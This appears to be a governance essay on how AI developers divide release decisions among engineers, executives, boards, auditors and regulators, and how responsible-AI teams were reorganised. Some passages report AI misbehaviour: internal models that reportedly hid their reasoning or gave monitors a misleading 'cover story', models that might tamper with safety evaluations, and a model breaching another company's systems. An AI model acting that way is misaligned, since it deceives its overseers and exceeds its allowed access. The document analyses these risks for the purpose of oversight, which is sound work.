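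When an executive makes the decision, the engineer has also done her job well once she has tested the model properly and reported the result clearly. If she had to decide herself, reporting a problem would mean either delaying her colleagues' work or taking responsibility for ignoring it. Engel and Duske's chart of governance tasks follows the same logic.

The view that executive decision rights end a company's reliance on engineers is partly right. The company no longer depends on engineers being willing to fight over a launch, as long as the executive wants to hear bad news. It still depends on their knowledge, because the chief executive of an AI company can't personally check whether a model would help somebody make a biological weapon.

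### Executives gain from a release

Executives often have more to gain from a launch than engineers do, since their pay and reputation may depend on growth. Anthropic's executives also have public shareholders to satisfy, now that its shares trade on Nasdaq.

Even an honest executive can make the wrong decision if she counts only the company's own costs. Suppose that delaying a model by a month for extra testing would cost the company $200 million and reduce the chance of a serious accident from 2% to 1%. If the accident would do $50 billion of damage, the delay would prevent an expected $500 million of harm, so it would be worthwhile for society, leaving aside what users lose by waiting. But if the company would pay for only $5 billion of the damage before going bankrupt, the delay would save it an expected $50 million, which is less than the delay costs, so an executive who thinks only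 of the company would launch without the extra testing.

The usual remedy is to give power to people who gain less from a release. Anthropic's trustees are one example, but a report needs their approval only in marginal-risk cases. The Responsible Scaling Officer is involved more often and can refuse to approve a report that the chief executive wants to approve. But the officer is an employee, and blocking the chief executive takes some courage.

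OpenAI's directors must consider only the company's mission when they make safety and security decisions. The mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, so a director who wanted to delay a risky release could set aside the lost revenue. The attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained this rule as one of 20 concessions when the company restructured, and Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group, considers it the most important of them.

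The obligation binds directors, who oversee release decisions, but executives make those decisions first. Almost anyone can also use a mission to benefit humanity to argue for a launch, because a delay postpones whatever good the model would do. The obligation is still better than leaving directors to weigh safety against the share price.

Companies can also reduce the executive's temptation to rush a release. They could leave launch dates out of her bonus, or make part of her pay depend on whether a product causes serious harm in the next three years. Tying pay to harm would be easier for harms that show up quickly, such as a wave of fraud, than for gradual ones, such as a model slowly making hiring less fair.

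### They see only what others pass up

An executive who decides from a summary may be relying on an engineer without knowing it. Suppose a concern passes from an engineer to a champion, then to the review board, an executive and the directors. If each of the four handovers has a 90% chance of passing the concern on accurately, the directors will hear an accurate version about 66% of the time (0.9^4). At 80% per handover, that falls to about 41%. The concern can be distorted without anyone lying, if each person shortens the report and softens its wording a little.

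If the engineer can also write directly to a director, and this second route works half the time independently of the main one, the chance that the concern gets through rises from 66% to about 83%. The routes won't be fully independent in practice, because an engineer who is afraid to tell her champion may also be afraid to write to a director.

The people who prepare papers for the top tier also have influence. At IBM, a project office under the chief privacy officer helps set the AI Ethics Board's agendas and keeps the board informed about company strategy and industry trends. A company of IBM's size needs such an office, but the board may never discuss a project that the office leaves off the agenda.

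Anthropic's procedure has one of the better safeguards against this. The directors and the Trust receive the internal comments as well as the finished report, so they can see which objections the authors rejected. At least 200 employees must also receive the full report. Until July 2026, everyone with ordinary clearance received it, but Anthropic narrowed the group because some information had become too sensitive to share so widely. The remaining staff get a version with minimal redactions, so many people have the chance to notice that an important test is missing.

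Outside reviewers can check the evidence too, but their criticism may arrive after the launch. Anthropic must commission an outside review when a report covers models that have crossed its threshold for automated AI research and the public version omits important information. The reviewers receive the report within a week of its submission to the directors and the Trust, and then have 30 days to comment. Anthropic hopes to hold the outside review before the directors' review and may later require this.

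Who produces the evidence also matters. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, covers a Financial Times report that in July 2026 OpenAI disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. If a company did scatter such a team among its product groups, the committee could keep the same powers, but the people writing its briefing papers would have managers who wanted to launch.

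Anthropic anticipates in its policy that AI systems may come to do much of the research behind a risk assessment while also being able to manipulate evidence. It therefore recommends that the industry meet very high standards of evidence at that stage, including analysis of whether a model has tampered with the results. An executive would then be relying on engineers who were relying on the model under review. She could ask which findings people had confirmed without the model's help, and treat the rest with more suspicion.

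### When everyone on the committee is responsible

Even well-informed executives can leave it unclear who made a decision. *AI and the Diffusion of Responsibility*, a column in the Canadian legal magazine Slaw, describes conversations with leaders in several sectors about who is responsible for AI risk. A common answer was "We have a committee." The committees included capable people from IT, legal and senior management, but they had other full-time jobs, and AI was one item among many. They could discuss a risk and make a recommendation without anyone being responsible for the consequences.

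The column is based on one writer's conversations, mostly about organisations that use AI, but the same problem could arise at a large developer. Suppose eight executives approve a model after a half-hour discussion. The security chief assumes the lawyers have checked the privacy risk, the lawyers assume the engineers have tested it, and the engineers assume the approval means somebody has accepted the risk. If customers' data leaks a month later, all eight executives can truthfully say they supported a group decision.

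*Slaw* recommends treating AI like other risks that cut across departments, with named risk owners, a stated appetite for risk and clear escalation paths. The committee can still meet, but one person has to sign off. In the example, the head of the product division might own the decision to launch and the security chief might own the claim that outsiders can't access the data, while the other six can advise them.

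Anthropic comes fairly close to this by naming two offices, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. The approval procedure has no rule for disagreements between them. The safest reading is that both must agree before a launch, but a company copying the arrangement should put that requirement in writing.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* assigns legal responsibility for complying with California's law to OpenAI OpCo LLC, and for complying with the EU's code to OpenAI Ireland Limited, whose directors oversee the relevant risks. Regulators therefore know which company to contact, but an engineer with a worrying test result needs to know which person will read it.

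Named owners can also become scapegoats. If a company makes a junior director of responsible AI accountable for every launch but lets the sales chief overrule her, it has moved the blame from engineers to somebody equally powerless. The owner must be able to refuse a launch, pay for more tests and see the raw results. Anyone who overrules her should become the owner.

Putting the reasons for a release in writing makes it harder to change them afterwards. OpenAI documents why it considers a model's risks acceptable, including foreseeable conditions under which that justification might stop holding. Recording those conditions is particularly useful. For the CV-screening feature, the executive might write that a launch is acceptable because recruiters will see applicants in random order, and that the decision lapses if anyone switches the ranking on. Six months later, an engineer who sees the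 ranking in use can point to the document and ask for a new decision, without having to persuade anyone that her judgement is better than the executive's.

Anthropic must explain in its Risk Reports whether the benefits justify the risks. It must also reconsider whether its decisions to use certain powerful models internally between reports still look reasonable. This is a good habit because an executive who knows she will have to defend a decision in a few months has a reason to ask harder questions now. But written reasons can become vague. Lawyers may worry about how a sentence would sound in court, and "we considered all relevant factors" is safer for the company than admitting that the tests were incomplete.

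Release is also a late stage to start writing safety documentation. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns through trial and error. A safety case is an organised argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. OpenAI presents safety cases as a goal and describes its guidelines as early. If executives had to approve a safety case during training, engineers would no longer decide alone whether to keep making a worrying model more capable.

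### Staff doubts about the strongest models

In November 2026, Mills reported for Axios that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be safely released (*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, 2026). She spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the debates, who described models that were far more powerful than the public ones and had proved difficult or even impossible to control in internal tests. Some of these models reportedly hid their reasoning or produced a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them.

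Some employees thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Employees also debated whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Researchers and other employees told Mills they feared that executives would choose profit over safety, and several thought executives no longer understood how serious the risks were.

OpenAI responded that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic argued that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that its responsibility begins in training. It said it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company, and that it had delayed the early training of a recent model to do more work on security.

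The report's sources work at two companies with unusually detailed rules for escalating risks, yet they doubted that the people at the top would make the right decision. Either the rules weren't working well, or executives had heard the concerns and weighed them differently, in which case the structure had worked as designed and the employees disagreed with the result. The report doesn't show that executives at either company overruled a safety recommendation. Its two dozen sources are anonymous and too few to show what most employees think, and worried employees are more likely to talk to a reporter.

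Some leaders have expressed similar worries in public. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promoted his chief scientist's proposal for industry-wide limits on AI development. Anthropic's head of alignment, who leads work on making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, wrote in September that development was quickly becoming too fast to keep safe. Executives may therefore be less out of touch than some employees think, but feel unable to stop while their competitors continue.

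A developer that kept a model internal would also avoid most of these approvals, which apply at public launch. OpenAI's safeguards for Critical models would still apply, and Anthropic would still have to publish a risk analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses certain risks significantly greater than those it has already analysed. But employees could use the model throughout those 30 days, unless an executive also had to approve its first internal use.

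## Checking the tiers through audit, whistleblowing and law

Directors can't tell from their briefing papers whether the tiers below them work, because the people who run those tiers write the papers. Many large companies therefore employ internal auditors, who check other employees' work and report to the directors instead of management. An engineer whose managers haven't acted on her warning also needs a way to raise it without going through them. Several governments now have rules about which of these checks an AI developer should have.

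### The three lines model at an AI developer

*Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) adapts the three lines model for AI companies. The model became popular after the financial crisis of 2007–2008, especially among banks.

| Line | Who belongs to it | What they do | Whom they report to |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Managers of AI products or research projects, up to an executive such as the chief technology officer | Build the product and manage its risks | More senior managers, and through them the directors |
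| Second | Risk, legal and compliance staff, under a chief risk officer | Advise product managers, and monitor and challenge them | The chief executive and the directors' risk committee |
| Third | Internal auditors, under a chief audit executive | Check the work of both other groups | The directors' audit committee |

In this scheme, the most junior person responsible for risk is the manager of one AI product or the lead researcher on one project. An engineer may still test the model, but her manager is responsible for the result. Schuett also advises against splitting the top job between two executives, because that can dilute responsibility.

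*Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) explains that directors then receive two separate reports, one from the chief risk officer on how large the risks are and one from the chief audit executive on how far to trust that assessment. In the triage example, the chief risk officer might report that 180 of 1,000 projects went to the review board. The chief audit executive might add that the number should have been higher, because the questionnaire has no question about access to bank accounts.

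Schuett thinks an ethics board that is independent of management could do some of the auditors' work, but "typically in addition to internal audit". Without auditors, a board that approves releases would be checking its own decisions. An advisory board avoids that conflict, but it usually considers the cases the company brings to it, whereas an auditor chooses what to examine.

The model has well-known weaknesses. Schuett cites a 2015 critique by Arndorfer and Minto, who looked at its past failures. Managers often had more to gain from taking risks than from reducing them. Risk staff were too close to those managers and often lacked the expertise to challenge them, and the auditors weren't always good enough. Extra layers can also give a company a false sense of security. As two other scholars whom Schuett quotes put it, "when there are several people in charge—no one really is". The extra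 layers also take time and cost money.

Schuett found no high-quality study of whether the three lines of defence model reduces risk, although the model is widely used. In a 2015 survey of 14,518 internal auditors in 166 countries, 75% of those familiar with it said their organisation followed it. There is slightly more evidence for internal audit on its own. A study of multinationals in Germany, which surveyed 37 chief audit executives, found that managers of audited business units perceived a greater fall in risk than managers of unaudited units. But managers might feel safer after an audit even if their risk had not fallen.

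AI developers have been slow to adopt the model. In 2023, Schuett found no public sign that any frontier developer had an internal audit function, although parent companies such as Alphabet had one. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) reported that outsiders were by then testing models for dangerous abilities, but found little evidence that anyone independent was checking how the companies governed themselves.

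### What an auditor would sample

People use "AI audit" for two different jobs, as Ema, Sato and colleagues (2023), in *Advancing AI Audits for Enhanced AI Governance*, point out. An auditor can examine an AI system, for example for bias, or she can examine the company's internal controls. Passing one audit says little about the other. A CV-screening model might treat men and women equally only because one engineer cared, at a company whose review board has never refused anything. (Three of the six researchers worked at Deloitte, which sells audits, but the distinction is useful anyway.)

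A governance-level audit, as Gomez and colleagues use the term, checks release gates, escalation and overrides. It relies mostly on interviews and documents, so it costs less than testing a model, but it can also miss a lot. Before its 2017 data breach, the credit-reporting company Equifax had risk registers and written policies for handling incidents, which might have impressed an auditor who read only the policies. But it had also left known security flaws unpatched, and attackers exploited them.

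To avoid this mistake, the auditor has to pick real cases and follow them through the tiers. Projects classified as low-risk are an obvious place to start, because they never reached the review board. She should draw the sample herself, since a product manager asked for typical projects will probably choose tidy ones. She should also classify each project from its design documents before reading the team's form, so the team's answer doesn't influence hers. A small random sample will probably miss the rare serious mistake, as the triage example showed, so she also needs to look where mistakes are likely.

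Overruled objections are harder to find, because the company can list only those that somebody wrote down. The auditor could take 20 worrying test results from engineers' records and follow each one upward to see who heard about it and who decided what to do. For the CV-screening feature, she would start with the engineer's comparison of men and women. At the company with three working tiers, she would find an executive's written decision. At the company with tiers only on paper, she would get no further than the two-page summary, which left the comparison out. If she had started with that company's review board minutes, she would have found no disagreement.

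Unmet conditions are probably easier to catch. If a company has missed a tenth of the conditions its review board set, a random sample of 30 conditions has about a 96% chance of including at least one failure (1 − 0.9^30). But the auditor has to test each one instead of accepting a ticked box. For Microsoft's Smart Impression, she could try to file a draft report without a radiologist's approval. If the condition was to retest a model within a month, she could ask for the dated results.

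An auditor looking for releases without approval has to start with what the company shipped, because the review board's approvals won't show her the products that skipped the board. Software can check every release against the approvals on file. Suppose a company shipped 400 releases that needed approval and has approvals for 388 of them. Some of the other 12 may be urgent security fixes that the rules allow. If ten of the 12 come from one division, the auditor should talk to its head before its engineers.

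Auditors can also sample complaints. Microsoft processed more than 11,000 submissions to its Security Response Center in 2025. An auditor there could take a few dozen that concern AI products and check whether the triage form or the review had already covered the problem. This sample would include only failures that somebody noticed, so it can't replace the others.

All these checks depend on the company keeping its records. Gomez and colleagues include a hypothetical audit finding in which a company deleted conversation data before investigators could use it. They suggest keeping data from flagged sessions for perhaps 90 days. Records of approvals and objections should be kept much longer. If an auditor visits once a year and the company deletes messages after 90 days, she can read only the last three months of discussion.

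### Access, independence and timing

An auditor who sees only policies and procedures can confirm that a company has a sensible rule, but not that anyone follows it. Gomez and colleagues cite Boeing's 737 MAX as a warning, where audits of what people did found that they systematically failed to follow Boeing's written procedures. To check whether a review board follows its procedures, an auditor needs interviews, incident records and internal messages.

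A governance audit rarely needs access to model weights, the numbers that make a trained model work. AI developers have good reason to restrict the weights, because a thief could run the model without any safeguards, but security is a poor excuse for hiding a review board's minutes. Some internal messages are sensitive too, but an auditor employed by the company can read these records on the company's secure systems. If the company still refuses access, she should report that she can offer only limited assurance and explain what she couldn't check.

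In-house auditors know the company and can see more of it, but outsiders may suspect them of being lenient with their employer. An outside firm looks more independent, but less so if it also tries to sell consultancy to the same client. Gomez and colleagues favour a mixture, in which a chief audit executive inside the company brings in outside specialists. Some in-house auditors will be former engineers, who shouldn't audit controls they recently helped to design.

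Schuett warns that senior managers often find informal ways to influence internal auditors. Directors can make this harder by setting the chief audit executive's pay and budget themselves. They will also struggle to find candidates for internal audit, because few people know both AI and auditing. Schuett suggests hiring some AI specialists and some auditors, and training each group in the other's field.

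Companies typically audit high-risk areas once a year. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major AI models come out roughly every 110 days, so a developer could release three between audits. They think annual audits are still suitable for governance, which changes more slowly than models. But some events should be reviewed before the next audit, such as a release without the required safety approvals. A rapid review of one problem takes six to eight weeks.

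Auditors can also delay a launch. OpenAI spent six months on safety research and testing before it released GPT-4 in 2023. Schuett thinks internal auditors would probably have found flaws in some of OpenAI's methods, and that fixing them might have taken weeks or months more. He argues that such delays can be in a company's interest. Alphabet lost $100 billion in market value after its chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration, though an audit of risk management wouldn't necessarily have caught the mistakes.

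### Going round a manager who won't listen

An engineer can follow every escalation rule and still fail to get a problem addressed if the person blocking her is the one the rules tell her to contact. Whistleblowing lets her report the problem to someone outside her management chain, either within the company or at a regulator.

Schuett imagines an engineer who becomes convinced that a model is showing early signs of seeking power. The research lead wants to release it anyway and threatens to fire her if she speaks up. Schuett suggests she could go to the internal auditors, who don't work for the research lead and can take the case straight to the directors. Because the auditors are also employees, she can show them confidential test results without leaking anything. Internal auditors don't usually handle such reports, and the arrangement would fail if management had too much influence over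 them. A company could reduce that risk by also naming a director whom employees can contact.

Over the past year, Microsoft has updated its whistleblower policy and process, partly to address concerns about AI. It wants employees to feel confident about reporting AI-related issues, but it doesn't explain what changed, say how many AI reports it has received, or give an example of one that delayed a release. Responsible AI is now one of the most prominent topics in its business conduct training, which 99% of employees have completed. The training may help people recognise a problem, but they also need to believe that reporting it won't damage their careers.

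The number of reports would be as ambiguous as the number of escalations, so auditors could instead look at what happened to the people who used the channel. If most of them had left the company or received worse appraisals within a year, their colleagues would have noticed too. Auditors could not check this for anonymous reports, and they would have to protect the names in the others.

California has made part of this a legal duty. SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, protects employees whose jobs involve assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. Large frontier developers must give these employees an anonymous way to report serious dangers inside the company, and must give anyone who files a report monthly updates on the company's response. Officers and directors must receive the reports and the company's responses at least once a quarter. An officer or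 director accused in a report does not receive that report.

This is a stronger right than Dave, the trust-and-safety worker in Ali and colleagues' study, had when he worried about being the person to stop a launch. But the law covers catastrophic risk, so it wouldn't help the engineer who found that a CV-screening feature favoured men. And if a launch is two weeks away, a quarterly report may not reach directors until long after it. For urgent cases, a company could let whoever receives the report hold the release for a few days while someone independent looks at the evidence.

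Even with a good whistleblowing channel, one employee has to recognise the danger, collect the evidence and risk her manager's anger. The tiers are supposed to relieve her of that burden. The channel is worth having for cases where the tiers fail, but a company that hears about most of its serious problems this way should fix its escalation rules.

### What outside rules demand

Outside rules can require a company to publish a document, appoint someone to a role, give someone the right to make a decision, or prove that its structure works. The main current rules mostly require documents and roles.

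| Rule | Main demands on the company | Kind of demand | Does it bind? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU general-purpose AI Code of Practice | Allocate responsibility for managing systemic risk and for assessing how well that works | Roles and a document, with some proof of performance | Voluntary to sign, but a way of complying with the EU's binding AI Act |
| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers and report incidents within 15 days | A document and a reporting channel | Yes, since January 2026 |
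| New York's RAISE Act | Publish a safety framework and report incidents within 72 hours | A document and incident reports | Yes, from 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Undergo an independent audit every year | Proof of performance, depending on what the auditor examines | Yes; the law takes effect at the start of 2027 and the audits begin in 2028 |
| White House accord | Form a safety team, hire an outside auditor, set control standards and hold a directors' review | Roles and documents | No |

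None of these main demands gives anyone the authority to make a decision, so a company could probably meet most of them and still let a product manager decide whether to launch.

The EU code has the most detailed requirements for internal structure. As Gomez and colleagues explain, its eighth commitment requires a developer to define, allocate and document responsibility for assessing how it manages systemic risk, which is roughly the danger of large-scale harm from the most capable models. The results must go to the directors or an equivalent body. This goes further than requiring a policy, because directors who have received a bad assessment can't easily claim that nobody told them. But the developer still picks the assessors, who can be employees or outsiders.

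Under SB 53, a large frontier developer must follow the framework it publishes and can be fined up to $1 million per violation if it doesn't. The framework must cover the company's internal governance and how it reviews risk assessments when deciding whether to deploy a model. If a framework says that no frontier model may launch without the review board's approval, an executive who ignores the board exposes the company to a fine as well as breaking an internal rule. The law may therefore strengthen a review board that already has power. It may also encourage lawyers to replace "must approve" with "will consider", which would be much harder to break.

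New York has already opened registration for large frontier developers, according to *New York RAISE Act* (2026), an article by the financial news site The Paypers. The law covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million, and fines for a first violation can reach $1 million. Its 72-hour limit for reporting critical safety incidents could be difficult for a company with many tiers. If the 72 hours start when an engineer discovers the incident, and the champion, the review board and an executive each take a day to consider it, no time is left to report it. The engineer needs a direct route to whoever notifies the state, and the review board can discuss the causes afterwards.

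Illinois's SB 315, which became law in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An audit could come closer to proving that a developer follows its framework than anything in California's or New York's law. But an auditor who only confirmed that the framework existed would add little to what the public can read on the company's website. Auditors would learn far more by sampling overruled objections and releases made without approval.

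Few engineers will read any of these laws. Large companies translate them into internal requirements. Microsoft, for example, analysed more than 100 enacted and proposed laws while rewriting its Responsible AI Standard, the rulebook its product teams follow. Engineers then don't have to interpret the law themselves, provided the internal requirements reflect it accurately.

### The White House accord

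On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with President Trump. Its four layers are controls on frontier models, internal monitoring, independent audits and oversight by directors. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) describes it as voluntary but "morally binding", with room for federal legislation later. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* for Axios, summarised the terms more bluntly, including "police yourselves" among them.

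The accord originally had no deadlines, but the White House announced five after a meeting with the companies on 3 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and will aim to have an independent committee of directors meet to review its compliance.

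The first dates are only weeks away, so it is too early to judge whether the companies have kept their promises. Hiring an auditor is much easier than completing an audit, and Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. Even a rapid review of the kind Gomez and colleagues describe takes six to eight weeks. If a company hired its auditor on the last day of December, the directors' committee would probably meet before the auditor had finished, and would have to rely on management's account of how well the company was complying.

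The auditor's task may also be narrow. According to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report carried by The Jerusalem Post, the internal team and the auditor are both supposed to "monitor model safety". The controls are meant to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". This danger is important, especially after an OpenAI model breached Hugging Face's systems. But an auditor could examine it thoroughly without asking whether an executive had overruled the engineers who warned about it.

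The companies could fix this without waiting for a law by writing contracts that let auditors see overruled objections and unmet conditions, speak to engineers without their managers present, and send their reports directly to the directors' committee. The accord's deadlines don't apply to Microsoft and IBM, which have two of the most fully documented review structures but aren't among the six signatories.

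## What happens to ethics offices and tiers when a company reorganises

A reorganisation might move half the people who run a company's governance tiers to another division within months of an auditor approving those tiers. Google, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI have all closed, merged or moved responsible-AI teams since 2021. They seldom explain these changes in detail, so much of the evidence comes from journalists who obtained internal messages or spoke to unhappy staff, who had more reason to talk than people content with a transfer.

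### Google's reorganisations from 2021 to 2026

In February 2021, soon after Timnit Gebru's departure, Google put its responsible-AI teams under one executive, Marian Croak. *Google's A.I. ethics team saga takes another turn* (Grant and Bass, 2021) described this as an attempt to stabilise the groups.

Another team, Responsible Innovation, reviewed individual projects against the company's AI principles and was the closest thing Google had to a single ethics office. Google's *2022 AI Principles Progress Update* (2022) records hundreds of reviews that year. Reviewers could approve a launch, approve it with recommendations or ask for more extensive rework. LaMDA, an early chatbot model, went through 11 reviews. Google also withheld its image generator Imagen from the public, partly because it tended to show people with lighter skin and to match jobs with gender stereotypes. In 2022, Google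 moved the team into its Office of Compliance and Integrity to centralise governance further.

A year later, Google was spreading the work out again. Reviews had more than doubled, to over 500, and most concerned putting generative AI into products. Google's *AI Principles Progress Update 2023* (2023) describes efforts to share much of the review operation among different functions and make it part of enterprise risk management, the company's system for managing all business risks. Some product areas already ran their own specialised reviews. Google wanted to handle more projects, which was reasonable given that it was already starting about two reviews every working day.

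In January 2024, Jen Gennai, who founded and led Google's Responsible Innovation team, left the team, and 90% of its members moved to trust and safety, in the global affairs division. According to Digital Watch's *Google restructures its responsible AI innovation team*, employees doubted that Google could keep its promise to develop AI responsibly. Trust and safety teams generally deal with fraud, abuse and harmful content. They know a lot about how people misuse products, but they may have less practice in judging whether the company should build a product at all.

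In April, Google moved a second group, the responsible-AI teams in Google Research, to Google DeepMind. Its chief executive, Pichai, told employees in *Building for our AI future* that they would be "closer to where the models are built and scaled". He expected this to make responsibility clearer at every level. The move was part of a wider plan to simplify decisions and help the company work faster. At the same time, Google was tightening some rules by standardising its launch requirements for AI features.

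By February 2026, Google was describing its approach to responsible AI as complete. *Our 2026 Responsible AI Progress Report* (Richardson and King, 2026) called it "fully embedded" in product development and research. Laurie Richardson ran trust and safety, and Helen King was DeepMind's vice president for responsibility.

That August, Demis Hassabis gave up the day-to-day management of DeepMind to become its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist. Koray Kavukcuoglu took over, reporting to Pichai. In *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, a set of messages to staff from Pichai and Hassabis, Pichai wrote that the company had to "accelerate all this work".

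Later that month, the Wall Street Journal reported that about 90 people who worked on AI responsibility would leave DeepMind for global affairs, which handles lobbying and public policy. Blueprint for Free Speech, a group that supports whistleblowers, summarised the Journal's report in *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*. According to the summary, these staff tested models for nuclear, biological and chemical risks and studied how people interact with chatbots, including the psychological effects.

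Some of them feared the move would make their research less independent. They also expected to know less about what the developers of Gemini, Google's main family of models, were doing, which would make it harder to ask the right questions and detect threats. Some asked to join research teams that were staying in DeepMind, and Google refused.

Google denied that its safety programmes would suffer, arguing that many of its teams work on AI safety and that bringing the responsibility teams together was "strengthening their ability to inform safety for our models and products". DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) dates the transfer to early September, so it is too early to know who was right. The internal email and message-board discussions that the Journal saw are good evidence of what staff feared, but they can't show whether the fears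 came true.

Google wanted its responsible-AI researchers closer to the models in 2024 and its responsibility teams closer to one another in 2026. Both aims are reasonable, but Google's argument for the first move also counts against the second.

### Microsoft kept one team and closed another

At the start of 2023, Microsoft had an Office of Responsible AI, which wrote rules and principles, and an Ethics and Society team, which helped designers and engineers apply them. *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams*, published in the technology newsletter Platformer, quotes a former member of the team, who recalled that product teams would read the office's principles and say, "I don't know how this applies." The Ethics and Society team showed them how, and wrote rules where none existed.

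Microsoft's Ethics and Society team had about 30 people at its largest, in 2020, including engineers, designers and philosophers. In October 2022, Microsoft cut it to about seven and moved most of the others elsewhere in the company. John Montgomery, a corporate vice president, told staff that the pressure from the chief executive and chief technology officer to get OpenAI's models to customers was "very very high". When an employee asked him to reconsider, he declined, but he said the team was evolving, not disappearing, because more of the work would happen inside product teams. Five months later, he called the remaining members to an online meeting, where they learned that Microsoft was closing the team.

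Even before the cuts, the team had limited power over launches. In 2022 it warned that Bing Image Creator could copy an artist's style from a prompt containing little more than the artist's name. It suggested blocking the names of living artists, among other safeguards. Employees told Platformer that Microsoft launched the tool in test countries without adopting either of the team's main suggestions, while Microsoft said it had modified the tool to address the concerns. On either account, Microsoft lost a source of warnings when it closed the team, but the team probably had no power to block a launch.

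Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI survived and now handles the Sensitive Uses cases. The company still has a Chief Responsible AI Officer, Natasha Crampton, who introduced the recent rewrite of its Responsible AI Standard in its 2026 report.

This is the closest we have to a direct comparison between a single team and a tier, because both faced the same pressure to ship at the same company. Product teams could ignore Ethics and Society's advice, but they were supposed to follow the rules the office wrote. If Microsoft had closed the office, somebody else would have had to maintain those rules. One company's experience can't prove that fixed duties protect a team, and the office may have survived because customers and regulators expected it to exist. Still, a team is easier to close when no other department's procedures depend on it.

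### Meta and OpenAI

Meta split up its Responsible AI team in November 2023, after laying off some members earlier that year, according to TechTarget's *Possible reasons for Meta disbanding its responsible AI team*. Kaur (2023) reported in *Meta moves members of its Responsible AI team to other groups* that most of them would join the generative AI group and some would go to AI infrastructure. Meta wanted them closer to the development of its core products, and said those joining generative AI would still support responsible AI across the company. In its statement, Meta did not say who would settle a disagreement between one of them and a new manager.

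OpenAI has closed specialist teams more than once. In 2023 it announced Superalignment, a team to research how to control AI systems much more capable than people, and pledged it 20% of the company's computing power. According to the technology news site TNW, OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, after its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left. The remaining members joined other research teams.

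Less than ten days later, OpenAI announced a new safety committee (Fortune, 2024). This became the directors' committee that can now delay a release, a power the researchers lacked. So OpenAI added a tier at the top in the same month that it lost a team of researchers further down, whose research the committee can't do.

Two other teams closed. Calcalist, an Israeli business newspaper, lists one that worked on readiness for artificial general intelligence. The other was the mission alignment team, which OpenAI created in 2024 to promote its mission of benefiting humanity. According to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*, the team's seven employees moved to other teams in early 2026, and its leader, Joshua Achiam, became "chief futurist". OpenAI's ethics chief, Chloé Bakalar, also left after about a year.

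The dispute over whether OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team is partly about what counts as a team. The Financial Times reported that the company had given areas such as biological and cyber risk to senior staff in existing teams. In TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), a spokesperson replied that the leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. In both accounts, senior specialists are in charge of separate risks. An engineer with a worrying test result would probably care more about knowing that Jain heads safety than about whether those specialists form a team.

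| Team | Its work | Where the people and duties went |
|---|---|---|
| Google's Responsible Innovation | Reviewing projects against the AI principles | 90% of staff to trust and safety; reviews increasingly part of company-wide risk management |
| Google Research's responsible-AI teams | Research on responsible AI | Google DeepMind |
| DeepMind's AI responsibility team | Testing for nuclear, biological and chemical risks; studying chatbots' effects on people | Global affairs |
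| Microsoft's Ethics and Society | Helping product teams apply principles; writing missing rules | Product teams, according to Montgomery; the Office of Responsible AI kept the company-wide rules |
| Meta's Responsible AI | Preventing harm from AI | Mostly the generative AI group, with some staff in AI infrastructure |
| OpenAI's Superalignment | Research on controlling very capable AI | Other research teams |
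| OpenAI's mission alignment | Promoting the company's mission | Staff to other teams |
| OpenAI's Preparedness | Assessing catastrophic risks | Senior specialists for each risk, under the head of safety |

After a reorganisation, a team's members are much easier to trace than its duties. A company can report that all seven members have new jobs without deciding who will take over the work they did together.

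### Closeness gives information, distance gives independence

OpenAI has argued most directly for bringing safety work closer to research. Johannes Heidecke, who had run safety systems since 2024, left as the company merged safety with research. Mark Chen, a senior executive, told employees that safety needed "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches, TNW reported.

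A specialist who sits with the engineers may hear about a change to the training data months before one in another division, who may have to work it out from the finished model. Engineers are also more likely to mention a vague worry to a colleague they have lunch with than to put it on a form.

A specialist inside a product team faces a conflict of interest when she finds a serious problem and the manager who writes her appraisal is also responsible for the launch date. She may also begin to interpret borderline results the way the people building the product do. Someone in a separate office can speak more bluntly but learns of fewer problems.

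Suppose a specialist inside a product team notices 80% of serious problems but presses only half of them, so the company has to face 40%. In a separate office, she would notice only 45% but press 90% of those, so the company would still have to face about 40%. With these invented numbers, where she works makes no real difference to how many serious problems the company has to face.

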